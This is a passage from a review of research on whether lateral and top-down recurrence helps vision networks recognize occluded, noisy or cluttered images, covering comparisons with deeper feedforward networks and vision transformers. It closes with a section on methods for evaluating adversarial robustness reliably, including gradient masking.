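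B-F was much more competitive on objects than on Spoerer and colleagues' digits. It did about as well as BT with one view and better than BT with two. It matched BL at 40 percent occlusion with one view, but it has about 40 percent more parameters than BL, so lateral recurrence still used its parameters more efficiently. Extra feature maps may help more with objects because 79 objects seen from many angles require more features than ten digits do.

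Larger filters helped less than they had before. B-K did no better than B on the digits at different distances, and about the same as B on the objects with one view. So the wider area that B-K's filters cover can't explain the advantage of recurrence in these tasks.

### How the activity changes over time

In *Discounting Occluders*, Ernst and colleagues also examined how the recurrent steps change a network's internal activity. They measured how far the last hidden layer's response to an occluded digit was from its response to the target alone and from its response to the occluder alone. The ratio of the first distance to the second fell from step to step, so the activity came to resemble the target more, relative to the occluder. In plots of the same activity, the categories overlapped at the first step and formed well-separated clusters at the last.

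This could be filling-in, but the ratio would also fall if the network's representation only moved away from the occluder. Ernst and colleagues favor the idea that recurrence discounts occluders. During training, the sum of the lateral and top-down weights became slightly negative, which fits suppression better than the purely excitatory weights of the contour example. This is weak evidence, because the sum can be negative even when some units strongly excite others. A slight bias toward inhibition might also just keep activity in a useful range.

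Lindsay, Mrsic-Flogel and Sahani (2023), in *Bio-inspired neural networks implement different recurrent visual processing strategies*, found that a network can clean up an image without cleaning up its early layers. They first trained a small feedforward network on clean MNIST digits and froze its weights. Then they added one of four kinds of recurrence to its first layer:

- lateral connections trained to classify degraded digits;
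- top-down connections from the second layer, trained on the same task;
- top-down connections trained to predict the first layer's response to clean digits, which the network then adds to the actual response;
- fixed lateral connections that imitate surround suppression, in which a neuron's response drops when the area around its patch of the image is also active.

The training images for the first two designs included pixel noise, blur, low contrast and occlusion. Freezing the original weights gave all four networks the same initial classifications, which were accurate for clean digits and less accurate for degraded ones, as in the masking experiments. All four then improved on degraded digits over two recurrent steps, while random recurrent weights gave no benefit.

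Predictive feedback made the first layer's response to a noisy digit more like its response to a clean one. In the two designs trained on degraded digits, first-layer activity instead became noisier over time, while activity in later layers became cleaner. Ernst and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer, so their result is compatible with either strategy.

If the visual system works like the trained networks, recordings from V1 might show no restoration of hidden features even though recurrence there helps recognition. Lindsay and colleagues applied their analysis to human fMRI data and found weak support for predictive feedback, but they consider the data too coarse to settle the question.

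### Lateral and top-down connections

Among the networks with only one kind of recurrence, BL consistently beat BT on debris, clutter and occluders. Ernst and colleagues suggest that lateral connections pass information directly between neighboring units, while a top-down signal has to travel up to a coarser layer and back and may lose detail on the way. Debris and occluders interrupt contours locally, so direct exchange between neighbors should help.

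The order reversed for strong pixel noise, where Spoerer and colleagues found 8.7 percent errors for BT and 11.5 for BL. At the lower noise level, BT, BL and BLT performed about equally. Every recurrent network did better than every feedforward one, although the researchers had expected no specific benefit from recurrence in this task, because the best linear filter for detecting an edge stays the same when independent noise is added to every pixel. They conclude that abstract information from the higher layer may help more with noise than information from neighboring units.

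These comparisons don't isolate the direction of the connections. BL has lateral connections in both hidden layers, but BT has top-down connections only from the second layer to the first, so BL has about 9,000 more parameters. The experiment by Lindsay and colleagues is better matched, because both kinds of trained connection end in the first layer of the same frozen network. Lateral and top-down connections produced nearly identical gains for each kind of degradation, and led the networks to give the same wrong answers to many images.

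The connections' training objective made more difference than where they ran. Predictive feedback significantly improved accuracy only for pixel noise and blur, while top-down connections trained on the task helped with all four degradations (noise, blur, low contrast and occlusion). Surround suppression helped most with blur, and significantly with noise and low contrast, but not with occlusion. So whether a network with lateral connections handles occlusion depends on how those connections got their weights.

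Recent top-down designs use longer loops. In *Deep Feedback Models*, Calhas and Oliveira (2025) combine part of a network's output with the image and run the whole network again, for five runs in total. Each run's contribution is smaller than the previous one's by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), which keeps the activity stable. They tested this on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with Gaussian noise of increasing strength in both training and testing.

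The feedback network was more accurate than its feedforward counterpart at every noise level. Their accuracies were 41.8 and 36.3 percent without noise, and 27.8 and 26.0 percent with the strongest noise. Noise thus reduced the feedback network's accuracy more, and its advantage fell from 5.5 percentage points to 1.8. Calhas and Oliveira describe their model as more robust to noise. It is more accurate on noisy images, but most of its advantage was already there on clean images. Running the network five times also takes more computation, which may account for part of the gain.

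In *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues use networks with predictive feedback to model recurrent processing in people. They begin by noting that such feedback had proved useful for noisy images before there was direct evidence that it explains brain activity.

### Degradations that were absent from training

Most of the networks described so far were trained and tested on the same kind of degradation. An attacker can use perturbations unlike those a network was trained on, so it matters whether lateral connections also help with new kinds of degradation.

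Montobbio, Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues (2019), in *KerCNNs*, trained networks only on clean images and tested them on degraded ones. Instead of learning lateral weights, they computed them from the bottom-up filters. If two filters respond to similar patterns at nearby positions, the connection between their units is strong. After the usual bottom-up step, the layer repeatedly averages its activity with the lateral signal:

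$$h^{t}=\tfrac12\big(K*h^{t-1}+h^{t-1}\big)$$

Here $K$ contains the computed lateral weights. These are positive and scaled to sum to one, so they spread activity among similar features and never suppress it. They add no parameters to the network.

The researchers covered MNIST digits with four soft-edged patches at random positions. With medium-sized patches, lateral connections raised accuracy from 26 to 52 percent. The best number of steps increased with patch size, as expected if activity has to spread across a wider gap. In another test, they cut the digits into strips and shifted each strip sideways or vertically by up to three pixels. Lateral connections raised accuracy on these images from 29 to 62 percent.

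Learned lateral connections did poorly under the same conditions. Montobbio and colleagues trained a network like Liang and Hu's on clean digits, with smaller bottom-up filters to keep the number of parameters equal. In most tests, it recognized degraded digits no better than the plain feedforward network. They contrast this with the success of Spoerer and colleagues, who trained their networks on cluttered digits, and conclude that learned recurrence doesn't generalize to disturbances it wasn't optimized for. The smaller filters may also have limited the recurrent network's performance.

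The computed connections also have limits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, they improved accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on occluded images, but by up to 16 points on images with shifted strips. On pictures of clothing, the gain under occlusion was about 10 points, less than half the gain on digits. Montobbio and colleagues attribute this to clothing being made up largely of uniform areas, where a patch interrupts no contour. The published gains also use the best number of steps for each level of degradation, which a user would not know in advance. Networks with a fixed two or three steps per layer still beat the feedforward network in nearly all tests.

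Montobbio and colleagues ran one adversarial test, using FGSM. At a medium perturbation size, accuracy on MNIST was 69 percent with the computed connections and 38 percent without them, perhaps because averaging over similar features blurs the fine pattern of the perturbation. At the largest sizes, the learned recurrent network sometimes did better than the computed one, which it did in no other test. FGSM is a weak attack, and accuracy under a stronger one could be much lower.

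Lateral weights can also come from how often features occur together. Hu and Mihalas (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields*, trained a small network on clean images, froze it and set the weight between features $j$ and $k$ at two positions to

$$W_{jk}=\frac{\langle f_j f_k\rangle}{\langle f_j\rangle\langle f_k\rangle}-1,$$

where $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the bottom-up responses and the angle brackets mean an average over the training images. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and each is on in 20 percent of images. If they are independent, both are on in 4 percent of images and the weight is $0.04/0.04-1=0$. If they occur together in 10 percent, the weight is $+1.5$, and if they do so in only 1 percent, it is $-0.75$. The rule needs no labels, and it produces excitation between compatible features and inhibition between incompatible ones.

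*Contextual Integration in Cortical and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Iyer, Hu and Mihalas, 2020) gives a reason for such weights. If a circuit estimates the probability of each feature at each location from its surroundings, its excitatory connections should follow the correlations between units, minus a general inhibitory signal.

The gains under noise were much larger on MNIST digits than on CIFAR-10 images. When noise replaced half of the pixels in MNIST digits, the lateral connections raised accuracy from 47 to 63 percent in the 2018 experiment. The 2020 paper's results table, as corrected in an *Erratum* (2020), gives a similar rise, from 48 to 63 percent. Accuracy on clean digits fell slightly in 2018, from 98.8 to 97.1 percent. On CIFAR-10, the gains under noise were only one or two points, and they disappeared when Hu and Mihalas also used two standard methods against overfitting,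 dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalizing large weights).

This kind of lateral connection couldn't fill the gap in the contour example. Hu and Mihalas use a rule in which surrounding units multiply a unit's bottom-up response instead of adding to it, so a unit with no input stays at zero however active its neighbors are. The rule can strengthen a faint feature or weaken an unlikely one, but it can't create one where an occluder has completely removed the signal, except indirectly in later layers.

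### Running for longer on harder images

A recurrent network can use more steps on a hard image than on an easy one. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, tested this with a larger BL network trained on ImageNet and on ecoset, another large set of photographs. After each step, they averaged the network's category probabilities over all steps so far and computed the entropy of the result:

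$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of category $i$. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit if the network gives two categories 50 percent each, and about 0.47 bits if it gives them 90 and 10 percent. The network stops once the entropy falls below a chosen threshold.

A high threshold gives quicker but less accurate answers than a low one. At one setting, the network gave quick, highly accurate answers for about half of the photographs and took more steps on the rest. With the same average amount of computation as feedforward networks, it was about as accurate. When it ran longer, it was slightly more accurate than feedforward networks with as many parameters.

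The stopping times also resembled human behavior. Twenty people sorted 96 pictures of isolated objects into animate and inanimate. The number of steps the ecoset-trained BL network needed for each picture predicted their response times better than any feedforward network did. One of the feedforward networks was an unrolled version of BL with separate weights for every step and more than seven times as many parameters. It classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than BL but predicted human response times less well, so reusing the same weights may help BL match people. Other people's response times predicted a person's times better than any of the networks did.

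These pictures showed clear objects on a plain background, so further tests are needed to show whether the match holds for degraded images. The stopping rule also depends on confidence, so if an image quickly produces high confidence in the wrong category, the network stops before later steps can correct the mistake.

*Incorporating Visual Cortical Lateral Connection Properties into CNN* reports a newer test of how accuracy depends on the number of recurrent steps, or loops. Its laterally connected network has the same architecture as Liang and Hu's and the same number of parameters as its feedforward control. On clean, grayscale CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose from 50 percent for the control to 56 percent with one loop and 59 percent with five. On a smaller set of natural images, accuracy peaked at three loops. Activity became sparser with each loop, meaning fewer units responded strongly.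 Feature maps with similar bottom-up filters also developed similar lateral weights, much as V1 neurons tend to connect to neurons that prefer the same orientation.

In a second network, the researchers used a penalty to push one set of lateral weights to be mostly excitatory and another to be mostly inhibitory. With the best version of this penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51 to 54 percent. They tested neither network on degraded images, so the gains show only that lateral connections can make a very small network better at recognizing ordinary images.

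Running a recurrent network for more steps doesn't always improve its performance. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* reports that networks trained on images with unchanging noise, unlike people, got no better when they processed an image for longer. The researchers suggest that this is because the networks had no internal noise to average out over time. The networks of Lindsay and colleagues had no internal noise either, yet they improved over time on static noisy digits. Recurrence can therefore help without averaging if the network learns a useful transformation during training.

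Results are also mixed across larger sets of models. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested a wide range of networks and human volunteers on objects with occlusion, missing parts, clutter and scrambled image structure. They describe the relationship between recurrence, model size and performance as "nuanced", whereas BL and BLT had a consistent advantage on small digit tasks.

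## Comparisons of recurrence with added depth and size

A recurrent network can outperform a feedforward control with the same number of parameters because its signals pass through more nonlinear stages, which could also be provided by adding layers to the feedforward network. In the debris experiments by Spoerer and colleagues, the laterally connected network BL updated its layers four times before giving its final answer, so its signals could pass through more of these stages than those of B-K, the feedforward network of similar size.

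### The unrolling argument

Suppose a recurrent network starts from $h^0=0$ and runs for $T$ steps on an image $x$:

$$h^t=F_\theta(x,h^{t-1}),\qquad \hat y=g(h^T)$$

Here $h^t$ is the activity of the whole network after step $t$, $\theta$ is its set of weights, and $g$ converts the last activity into category scores. A corresponding feedforward network has $T$ stages. Stage $t$ has its own weights $\theta_t$ and receives the image and the output of the previous stage. If every $\theta_t$ equals $\theta$, the two networks give identical scores for every image.

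Let $\mathcal R_T$ be the set of functions that the recurrent design can compute in $T$ steps, and $\mathcal F_T$ the set that the feedforward design can compute with any weights. Then $\mathcal R_T\subseteq\mathcal F_T$, and for any loss $L$

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F_T}L(f)\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal R_T}L(f).$$

A deep enough feedforward network can therefore compute any function that a recurrent network can, so the best feedforward network has a loss at least as low as the best recurrent one. A recurrent network and its feedforward equivalent respond identically to every image, so any adversarial perturbation that fools one also fools the other.

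*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) extends the argument to noisy networks. If an experimenter only sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, no number of trials can distinguish a recurrent network from its feedforward twin. Internal recordings can distinguish them. In an example with four noisy units, recording one unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

But the inequality compares the best possible weights, and training may not find them. It also assumes a fixed $T$ and allows a feedforward network of any size. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte therefore ask which networks are "realistic", meaning that they fit in an animal's brain or can run on available hardware. Some realistic recurrent networks become too large when unrolled. Others have no exact finite feedforward equivalent, such as a network that keeps updating its estimate of a moving scene for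 as long as input arrives.

In the contour example from the previous section, lateral connections between immediate neighbors need one update to reach the middle of a one-unit gap and three to reach the middle of a five-unit gap. A recurrent network can run longer on the wider gap. A feedforward network needs either larger filters or enough layers for the widest gap it will process. However, it can use different weights in each layer. With a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.4, the middle unit of the one-unit gap reaches its final value of 1.18 after one update instead of many.

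### What the comparison holds equal

Unrolling a recurrent layer with one million weights over ten steps gives a ten-layer feedforward network that performs the same number of multiplications. If each of those layers has its own weights, the network has ten million parameters. Whether recurrence seems to help therefore depends on whether researchers match recurrent and feedforward networks by parameters, units, depth or computation.

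Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, tested how much residual networks benefit from having separate weights in each layer. A residual network whose layers share weights is equivalent to a recurrent network, $h_t=K(h_{t-1})+h_{t-1}$, that applies the same correction $K$ at every step. Sharing weights preserved most of the accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a recurrent network with two interconnected stages beat ordinary residual networks that had more parameters.

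Liao and Poggio computed the network's normalization statistics (the mean and spread used to rescale activity) separately for each step, because accuracy usually suffered when all steps shared them. They also offered a conjecture they call radical, that very deep networks work well because they approximate recurrent computations.

Newer results come from vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and pass information between them in a series of blocks. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual stack of different blocks with a single block applied repeatedly, and trained both versions on ImageNet in the same way. In the table, width is the number of values that represent each patch, and every network applies 12 blocks in total, counting repeats.

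| Held equal | Blocks | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width and computation | 12 different | 768 | 86.6 million | 78.9% |
| | 1 reused | 768 | 8.6 million | 77.9% |
| Width and computation | 12 different | 384 | 22.0 million | 78.2% |
| | 1 reused | 384 | 2.5 million | 68.1% |
| Parameters (approximately) | 12 different | 240 | about 8.7 million | 74.7% |
| | 1 reused | 768 | 8.6 million | 77.9% |

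When width and computation are equal, networks with separate weights do better than networks that reuse them, by one point if the networks are wide and by ten if they are narrow. When the number of parameters is equal, networks that reuse weights do better because they can be wider, but the wider network also does more computation. These comparisons used clean photographs and repeated a whole block instead of adding lateral connections, but the same ambiguity affects the comparisons on degraded images.

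Ordinary training sometimes produces nearly recurrent networks even when layers aren't required to share weights. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, trained networks with a few reused blocks to reproduce the activity of every layer in an existing vision transformer. With two blocks, they recovered 96 percent of the ImageNet accuracy of DINOv2, a widely used vision model. Whether a network is called "feedforward" or "recurrent" can therefore depend more on how engineers specified it than on what it computes.

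### Occluded objects and computational depth

Kang and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison for occlusion. In their main task, networks had to name two items of clothing in a picture, with the front one covering 50 to 75 percent of the one behind. Among networks with the same number of layers, the recurrent ones generally did better. A control with all the parameters of a recurrent network, but run for only one time step, did worse than every recurrent and feedforward network. Additional steps improved accuracy without adding parameters, so the benefit came from the extra processing.

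Adding layers provided a similar benefit. Kang and colleagues define computational depth as the largest number of times that a signal passes through a set of weights and then a nonlinearity. For an ordinary recurrent network, this is roughly the number of layers plus the number of recurrent iterations. Accuracy rose with computational depth, leveling off above about eight, and was only weakly related to parameter count. A feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers outperformed most of the recurrent networks, but it also had four times as many units per layer as the basic feedforward network, so its advantage may not come from depth alone.

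Forcing some layers of this deep network to share weights made it slightly worse. Its success also did not seem to come from learning a recurrent solution, since the weights it learned were different. This differs from the result for vision transformers and suggests that training leads to repeated computation in some designs but not others.

The recurrent networks nevertheless learned a distinctive solution. Almost all of them recognized the hidden item better when they had to name the front item first, one step earlier, than when they had to name only the hidden item. Feedforward networks that named both at once did slightly worse on the hidden item than those that named it alone. To test whether the recurrent networks were using the front item to recognize the hidden one, the researchers replaced a network's internal activity after the first step with activity from a picture in which only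 the front item differed. Recognition of the hidden item dropped significantly, while recognition of the front item barely changed.

So the recurrent networks learned to account for the occluder. But feedforward networks also do better when they identify the front item first. The order in which a network identifies the two items therefore seems to matter more than recurrence, although recurrence makes that order easier to arrange.

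### A test across sixteen kinds of degradation

Maniquet and colleagues asked whether recurrence helps across a wider range of degradations, and whether it makes networks behave more like people. They used objects from eight categories, including cats, buses, bananas and fire hydrants. The control condition showed each object on a plain gray background. The 16 manipulations were:

- light or heavy clutter behind the object (2 conditions);
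- black blobs over 40 or 80 percent of the object, either many small ones or a few large ones (4);
- deletion of 40 or 80 percent of the object, through small or large disks (4);
- a full occluder with small or large holes that left 40 or 80 percent of the object hidden (4);
- phase scrambling, which randomizes how the fine or the coarse patterns of an image line up (2).

The researchers analyzed data from 218 people after excluding 13 for low accuracy. Each picture appeared for 50 milliseconds, followed by either a blank screen or a 300-millisecond noise mask. Masking significantly reduced accuracy in the eight hard conditions, where people averaged below 90 percent, but not in the nine easy ones. Conditions with larger masking effects also had longer response times, with a correlation of 0.92. Maniquet and colleagues take this as confirmation that the hard conditions require recurrent processing,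 but it is stronger evidence that they require time, for the reasons given in the section on masking.

The 15 networks came from three families. Five were variants of a design called B: one without recurrence, one with lateral connections, one with top-down connections, one with both, and a deeper feedforward control. Eight were variants of CORnet with a similar range of connections, including two with lateral connections in only one layer and a deeper feedforward control. The last two were VGG11 and VGG16, feedforward networks with 11 and 16 layers. The networks had between 4.5 million and 110 million parameters.

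All the networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs and then received further training on 32,000 pictures of the eight categories. The researchers repeated this second stage 20 times for each network. They then tested the networks on 100 new objects per category under every condition.

Adding recurrence to a small network generally raised its accuracy, but adding feedforward layers had about the same effect. Across the 15 networks, parameter count correlated with accuracy at 0.69, more strongly in the hard conditions (0.75) than in the easy ones (0.55). After controlling for size, recurrence had no significant effect on accuracy ($p=0.34$). VGG16, the largest network, was the most accurate, by about 10 percent on average.

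Recurrence didn't make the networks more like humans in which conditions were hard for them. In both families that included recurrent networks, the deeper feedforward control matched the human pattern of difficulty better than any recurrent variant, and VGG16 matched it best. Lateral and top-down connections had no distinct effects on recognition under particular kinds of degradation.

The remaining comparison was between human and network confusions, such as how often each called a cat a bird. Among the nine recurrent networks, larger ones matched human confusions less closely, with a correlation of $-0.84$ between size and match. The larger recurrent networks also tended to have more kinds of recurrent connection, so this correlation can't separate the effect of size from that of recurrence. Size and match were not significantly related among the six feedforward networks. VGG16 and the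 deeper CORnet control matched human confusions about as well as the reliability of the human data allowed.

These results are strong evidence against a large, general benefit from recurrence in these networks. They are weaker evidence that recurrence has no benefit at all, because fifteen networks are a small sample for separating the effects of architecture and size, and a nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no difference. The deeper controls also gained parameters and layers together, which may be why parameter count predicted accuracy here but not in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

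Maniquet and colleagues ran every recurrent network for five steps but evaluated its answer at only one. They say that measuring performance over time or implementing recurrence in other ways might reveal differences. They also suggest training on images chosen to require recurrent processing. They had trained their networks on objects on natural or gray backgrounds, without the blobs, deletions and scrambling used in the test. Experiments by Montobbio and colleagues suggest that learned lateral weights rarely help with degradations absent from training.

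### Training on occluded images

Feedforward networks may also fail because of their training data. A network trained only on whole objects may fail on fragments because they are unfamiliar, whereas people see partly hidden objects all their lives. *Now You See Me* (2023) reports that convolutional networks trained on occluded images recognized occluded objects better than networks trained on unoccluded images, and that the gap grew with the size of the occlusion. Training on light occlusion also helped with heavy occlusion, but networks trained on heavy occlusion had no advantage when tested on lighter occlusion.

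The same experiments showed no effect of depth among residual networks with 50 or more layers. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' results, in which the benefit of depth leveled off in much shallower networks. Adding layers indefinitely therefore does not solve the problem of occlusion.

Training on occlusion is also not always enough. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that a standard convolutional network was unreliable on real occluded objects even after training on severe occlusion. Replacing the network's final layers with a model of how parts make up an object improved its accuracy. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) reports that success with uniform masks doesn't guarantee success with real occluders. It also tested a convolutional network combined with a Hopfield network, much like the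 attractor model of Tang and colleagues. A model that classified objects by combining votes from their parts did better and agreed more closely with people.

AlexNet was trained on whole objects, so unfamiliarity with degraded images can explain why it fails to recognize some that people can. Its errors are therefore weaker evidence for recurrence in the brain. But unfamiliarity can't explain differences between networks trained on the same degraded images, such as B-K and BL, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that lateral connections help small networks.

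Feedforward networks have also improved since the comparisons with AlexNet. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (2024) tested models on real and artificial occlusion. Modern convolutional networks were more accurate than older ones, and vision transformers were more accurate still, only modestly below people. Objects seen through fences or leaves remained much harder for the models, especially the convolutional ones. These images resemble the bubbles and apertures in the human experiments, so the success of transformers on other occluders doesn't settle whether recognizing such images requires recurrence.

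Occlusion remains a problem for systems that act on visual input. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera images and written instructions, on tasks where an obstacle hid the object the robot had to handle. Most models' success rates dropped sharply from light to heavy occlusion. A method that generates an imagined view from another angle did better. These tasks also require the model to locate the object and plan a movement, so a model may fail even when it recognizes the object.

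### Efficiency, timing and neural fit

Defenders of recurrence can accept the unrolling argument and still argue that loops matter, because reusing neurons saves brain space and the energy needed to grow and maintain connections. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte add that having fewer connections to learn might allow learning from fewer examples, although they acknowledge that large feedforward networks generalize surprisingly well. These savings depend on repeating the same operation being useful, which is not true of every deep computation.

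In *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) tested whether recurrent connections can replace layers on ImageNet. Adding standard recurrent units to a six-layer network improved its performance only slightly. The recurrent network did not do substantially better than a control with the same parameters that ran for just enough steps to use each recurrent connection once. Making the feedforward network wider or deeper helped more and used fewer parameters.

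They then designed a unit that added gating, which lets the unit's current state determine how much new input it accepts, and bypassing, which lets the first feedforward signal pass through unchanged. A typical network from an automated search over ways of connecting such units nearly matched ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, with about half as many layers and 75 percent of the parameters. The network from the search also had long-range feedback, so its performance can't be attributed to lateral recurrence alone.

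Recurrence compares more favorably when network size is measured in units instead of parameters, because an extra time step adds no units. The published version of this work, *Recurrent Connections in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream Mediate a Trade-Off* (2022), concludes that recurrence allows a high-performing network to fit inside the cortex. Maniquet and colleagues agree that recurrence can improve accuracy without adding units.

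Spoerer and colleagues' recurrent network, which stops once it is confident, also predicted human response times better than feedforward networks did. This doesn't conflict with the results of Maniquet and colleagues, who compared final answers, because a model can make errors unlike people's and still take longer on the images that people are slow to recognize.

The evidence from neural recordings is less clear. With one fixed mapping from network units to neurons, Nayebi and colleagues' recurrent networks predicted late responses in V4 and IT better than the basic feedforward network did. This was partly because the image disappeared after 100 milliseconds, and a feedforward network can't sustain activity without an image. When the image stayed on for the feedforward network only, that network slightly outperformed the best recurrent networks on late responses but did worse on early ones.

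They also fitted a new mapping for each moment. With these mappings, the deepest feedforward networks and the main recurrent network lost about as much predictive accuracy between early and late responses as shallow networks did. Kar and colleagues had found that deeper networks fit late IT activity better, but this benefit may be noticeable only when the comparison includes very shallow networks.

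Object solution times distinguished recurrent from feedforward networks more clearly. Nayebi and colleagues assigned the layers of each feedforward network to successive moments between 70 and 260 milliseconds, so that these networks could also solve some images earlier than others. The better recurrent networks predicted the order in which IT solved the images more accurately than even the deepest feedforward networks. Letting each unit's activity fade gradually, without connections between units, produced little of this advantage. However, some shallow feedforward networks predicted solution times about as well as the recurrent ones after the researchers fitted a linear mapping from network layers to IT activity at each moment.

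## What a strong attack on a recurrent network requires

A white-box attack on a recurrent network depends on the gradient computed back through the time steps. If that gradient is wrong or incomplete, the attack can fail even though harmful perturbations exist.

Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case robustness. Researchers can tighten this limit by combining attacks image by image. For $n$ images and a set of attacks $A$,

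$$\text{worst-case score}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x_i))=y_i\}\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x_i))=y_i\},$$

where $a(x_i)$ is the version of image $i$ that attack $a$ produces. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves an accuracy of 50 percent, but together they show that the worst-case score is zero.

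### What a single step can miss

The one-step attack FGSM tries only one perturbation per image. Suppose an attacker may change a single pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The network's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, and the answer is correct while the margin is positive. Let the margin after a change of $\delta$ levels be

$$m(\delta)=\frac{(\delta-4)^2}{8}-1.$$

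The original image has a margin of 1. The margin falls as $\delta$ rises from zero, so FGSM takes the full step to $\delta=8$, where the margin is 1 again and the answer is still correct. An attack that moves one level at a time reaches a margin of 0.125 at $\delta=1$ and causes an error at $\delta=2$, where the margin is $-0.5$. FGSM skips the range between about 1.2 and 6.8 levels, where every change would cause an error.

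PGD, which takes many small steps, can fail too. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two causes, the fixed step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy. This loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With two labels, its gradient is proportional to $1-p_y$. If the correct label's score is 10 points higher than the other, $1-p_y$ is about 0.00005. Multiplying all scores by 20 leaves the network's decisions unchanged but reduces $1-p_y$ to about $10^{-87}$, which a computer typically rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Lateral excitation could have a similar effect if it raises activity, and with it the scores, at every time step.

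A perturbation can also produce a high loss without causing an error. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, describe an image for which one perturbation reached a loss of 1.196, but the network still classified the image correctly. The perturbation reduced the probability of the correct label to 30 percent, but the next label had only 20 percent. Another perturbation within the same budget reached a lower loss, 1.057, but caused an error because it left the correct label at 35 percent and raised a wrong one to 57 percent.

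### Gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients misleading to an attacker. The researchers' new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

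- **A one-step attack works better than an iterative one.** The iterative attack has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.** The white-box attacker knows more, so the gradient must be misleading.
- **Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.** Such a budget would let the attacker replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat.
- **Accuracy stops falling as the budget grows.** A larger budget includes all the smaller perturbations and adds new ones.
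- **Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.** An attack with a useful gradient should do better than chance.

These signs are evidence of masking, but their absence doesn't prove robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat a checklist of such signs as a sufficient test. They argue that the checklist misses some cases and can't be conclusive for defenses that add random noise.

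Deep equilibrium models, which apply one layer repeatedly until its activity stops changing, provide a clear example of masking. Yang, Pang and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models*, adversarially trained such models on CIFAR-10 images. The gradient formula first used for the attack assumed that the activity had settled, but one model ran for too few iterations to settle. It classified 78 percent of unperturbed images correctly and 80 percent under PGD, so the attack was useless. Computing the gradient by unrolling some iterations instead lowered accuracy under PGD to 37 percent, and a black-box attack lowered it to 6 percent.

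### Attacking a network that runs over time

A recurrent network's decision boundaries change at every time step, so a perturbation that fools it after two steps may not fool it after five. To compare time steps fairly, *Predify* (2021), which adds predictive feedback to existing networks, used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly at every step, and its attack aimed for the same wrong label each time. Without such controls, a step could look more robust only because the network is more accurate at that step.

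The attack must also target the output that the network uses. Yang and colleagues read the answer from an early state of a deep equilibrium model. Accuracy was 75 percent when the attack used the gradient of the final state, but only 12 percent when it used the gradient of an intermediate state. Some networks, like the one by Spoerer and colleagues, stop once they are confident. A perturbation can change when they stop, so a test at a fixed step would not measure how they perform in use.

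The gradient has to be computed through the earlier steps as well. For example, in a single linear unit with $h_1=x$ and $h_2=x-1.5h_1=-0.5x$, raising the input lowers the final activity. An attacker who treats $h_1$ as a constant calculates a gradient of $+1$ instead of $-0.5$ and pushes the input in the wrong direction.

Computing the gradient through all the recurrent steps can create numerical problems. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.5, it shrinks to about a millionth of its size after 20 steps. If each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows more than 3,000-fold. A tiny gradient can also reflect real robustness, because a network that settles into the same state for all nearby images resists small changes. Attacks that don't use the gradient help distinguish this robustness from gradient masking.

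Saturated units cause a similar problem. The attractor model by Tang and colleagues converts AlexNet's activity to $+1$ or $-1$ before the recurrent steps begin. The gradient of this conversion is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where a tiny change can flip a unit. A plain gradient attack would therefore fail on this model whether or not its attractors correct perturbations. Athalye and colleagues handle such operations by running the network unchanged and substituting a smoother function only when they compute the gradient.

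Even without saturation, a gradient with many zeros can hinder an attack. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) tested spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses over several time steps, and reported that one undefended design appeared about as robust as several leading defenses. Its gradients were well defined but sparse, which tends to make the attacker's search less effective.

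Settling into an attractor doesn't guarantee robustness either, though Yang and colleagues note that one might expect it to help a deep equilibrium model resist small perturbations. With ordinary training, their model classified 93 percent of unperturbed images correctly and none under PGD. With adversarial training, these models were about as robust as feedforward networks of similar size under the strongest attacks tried.

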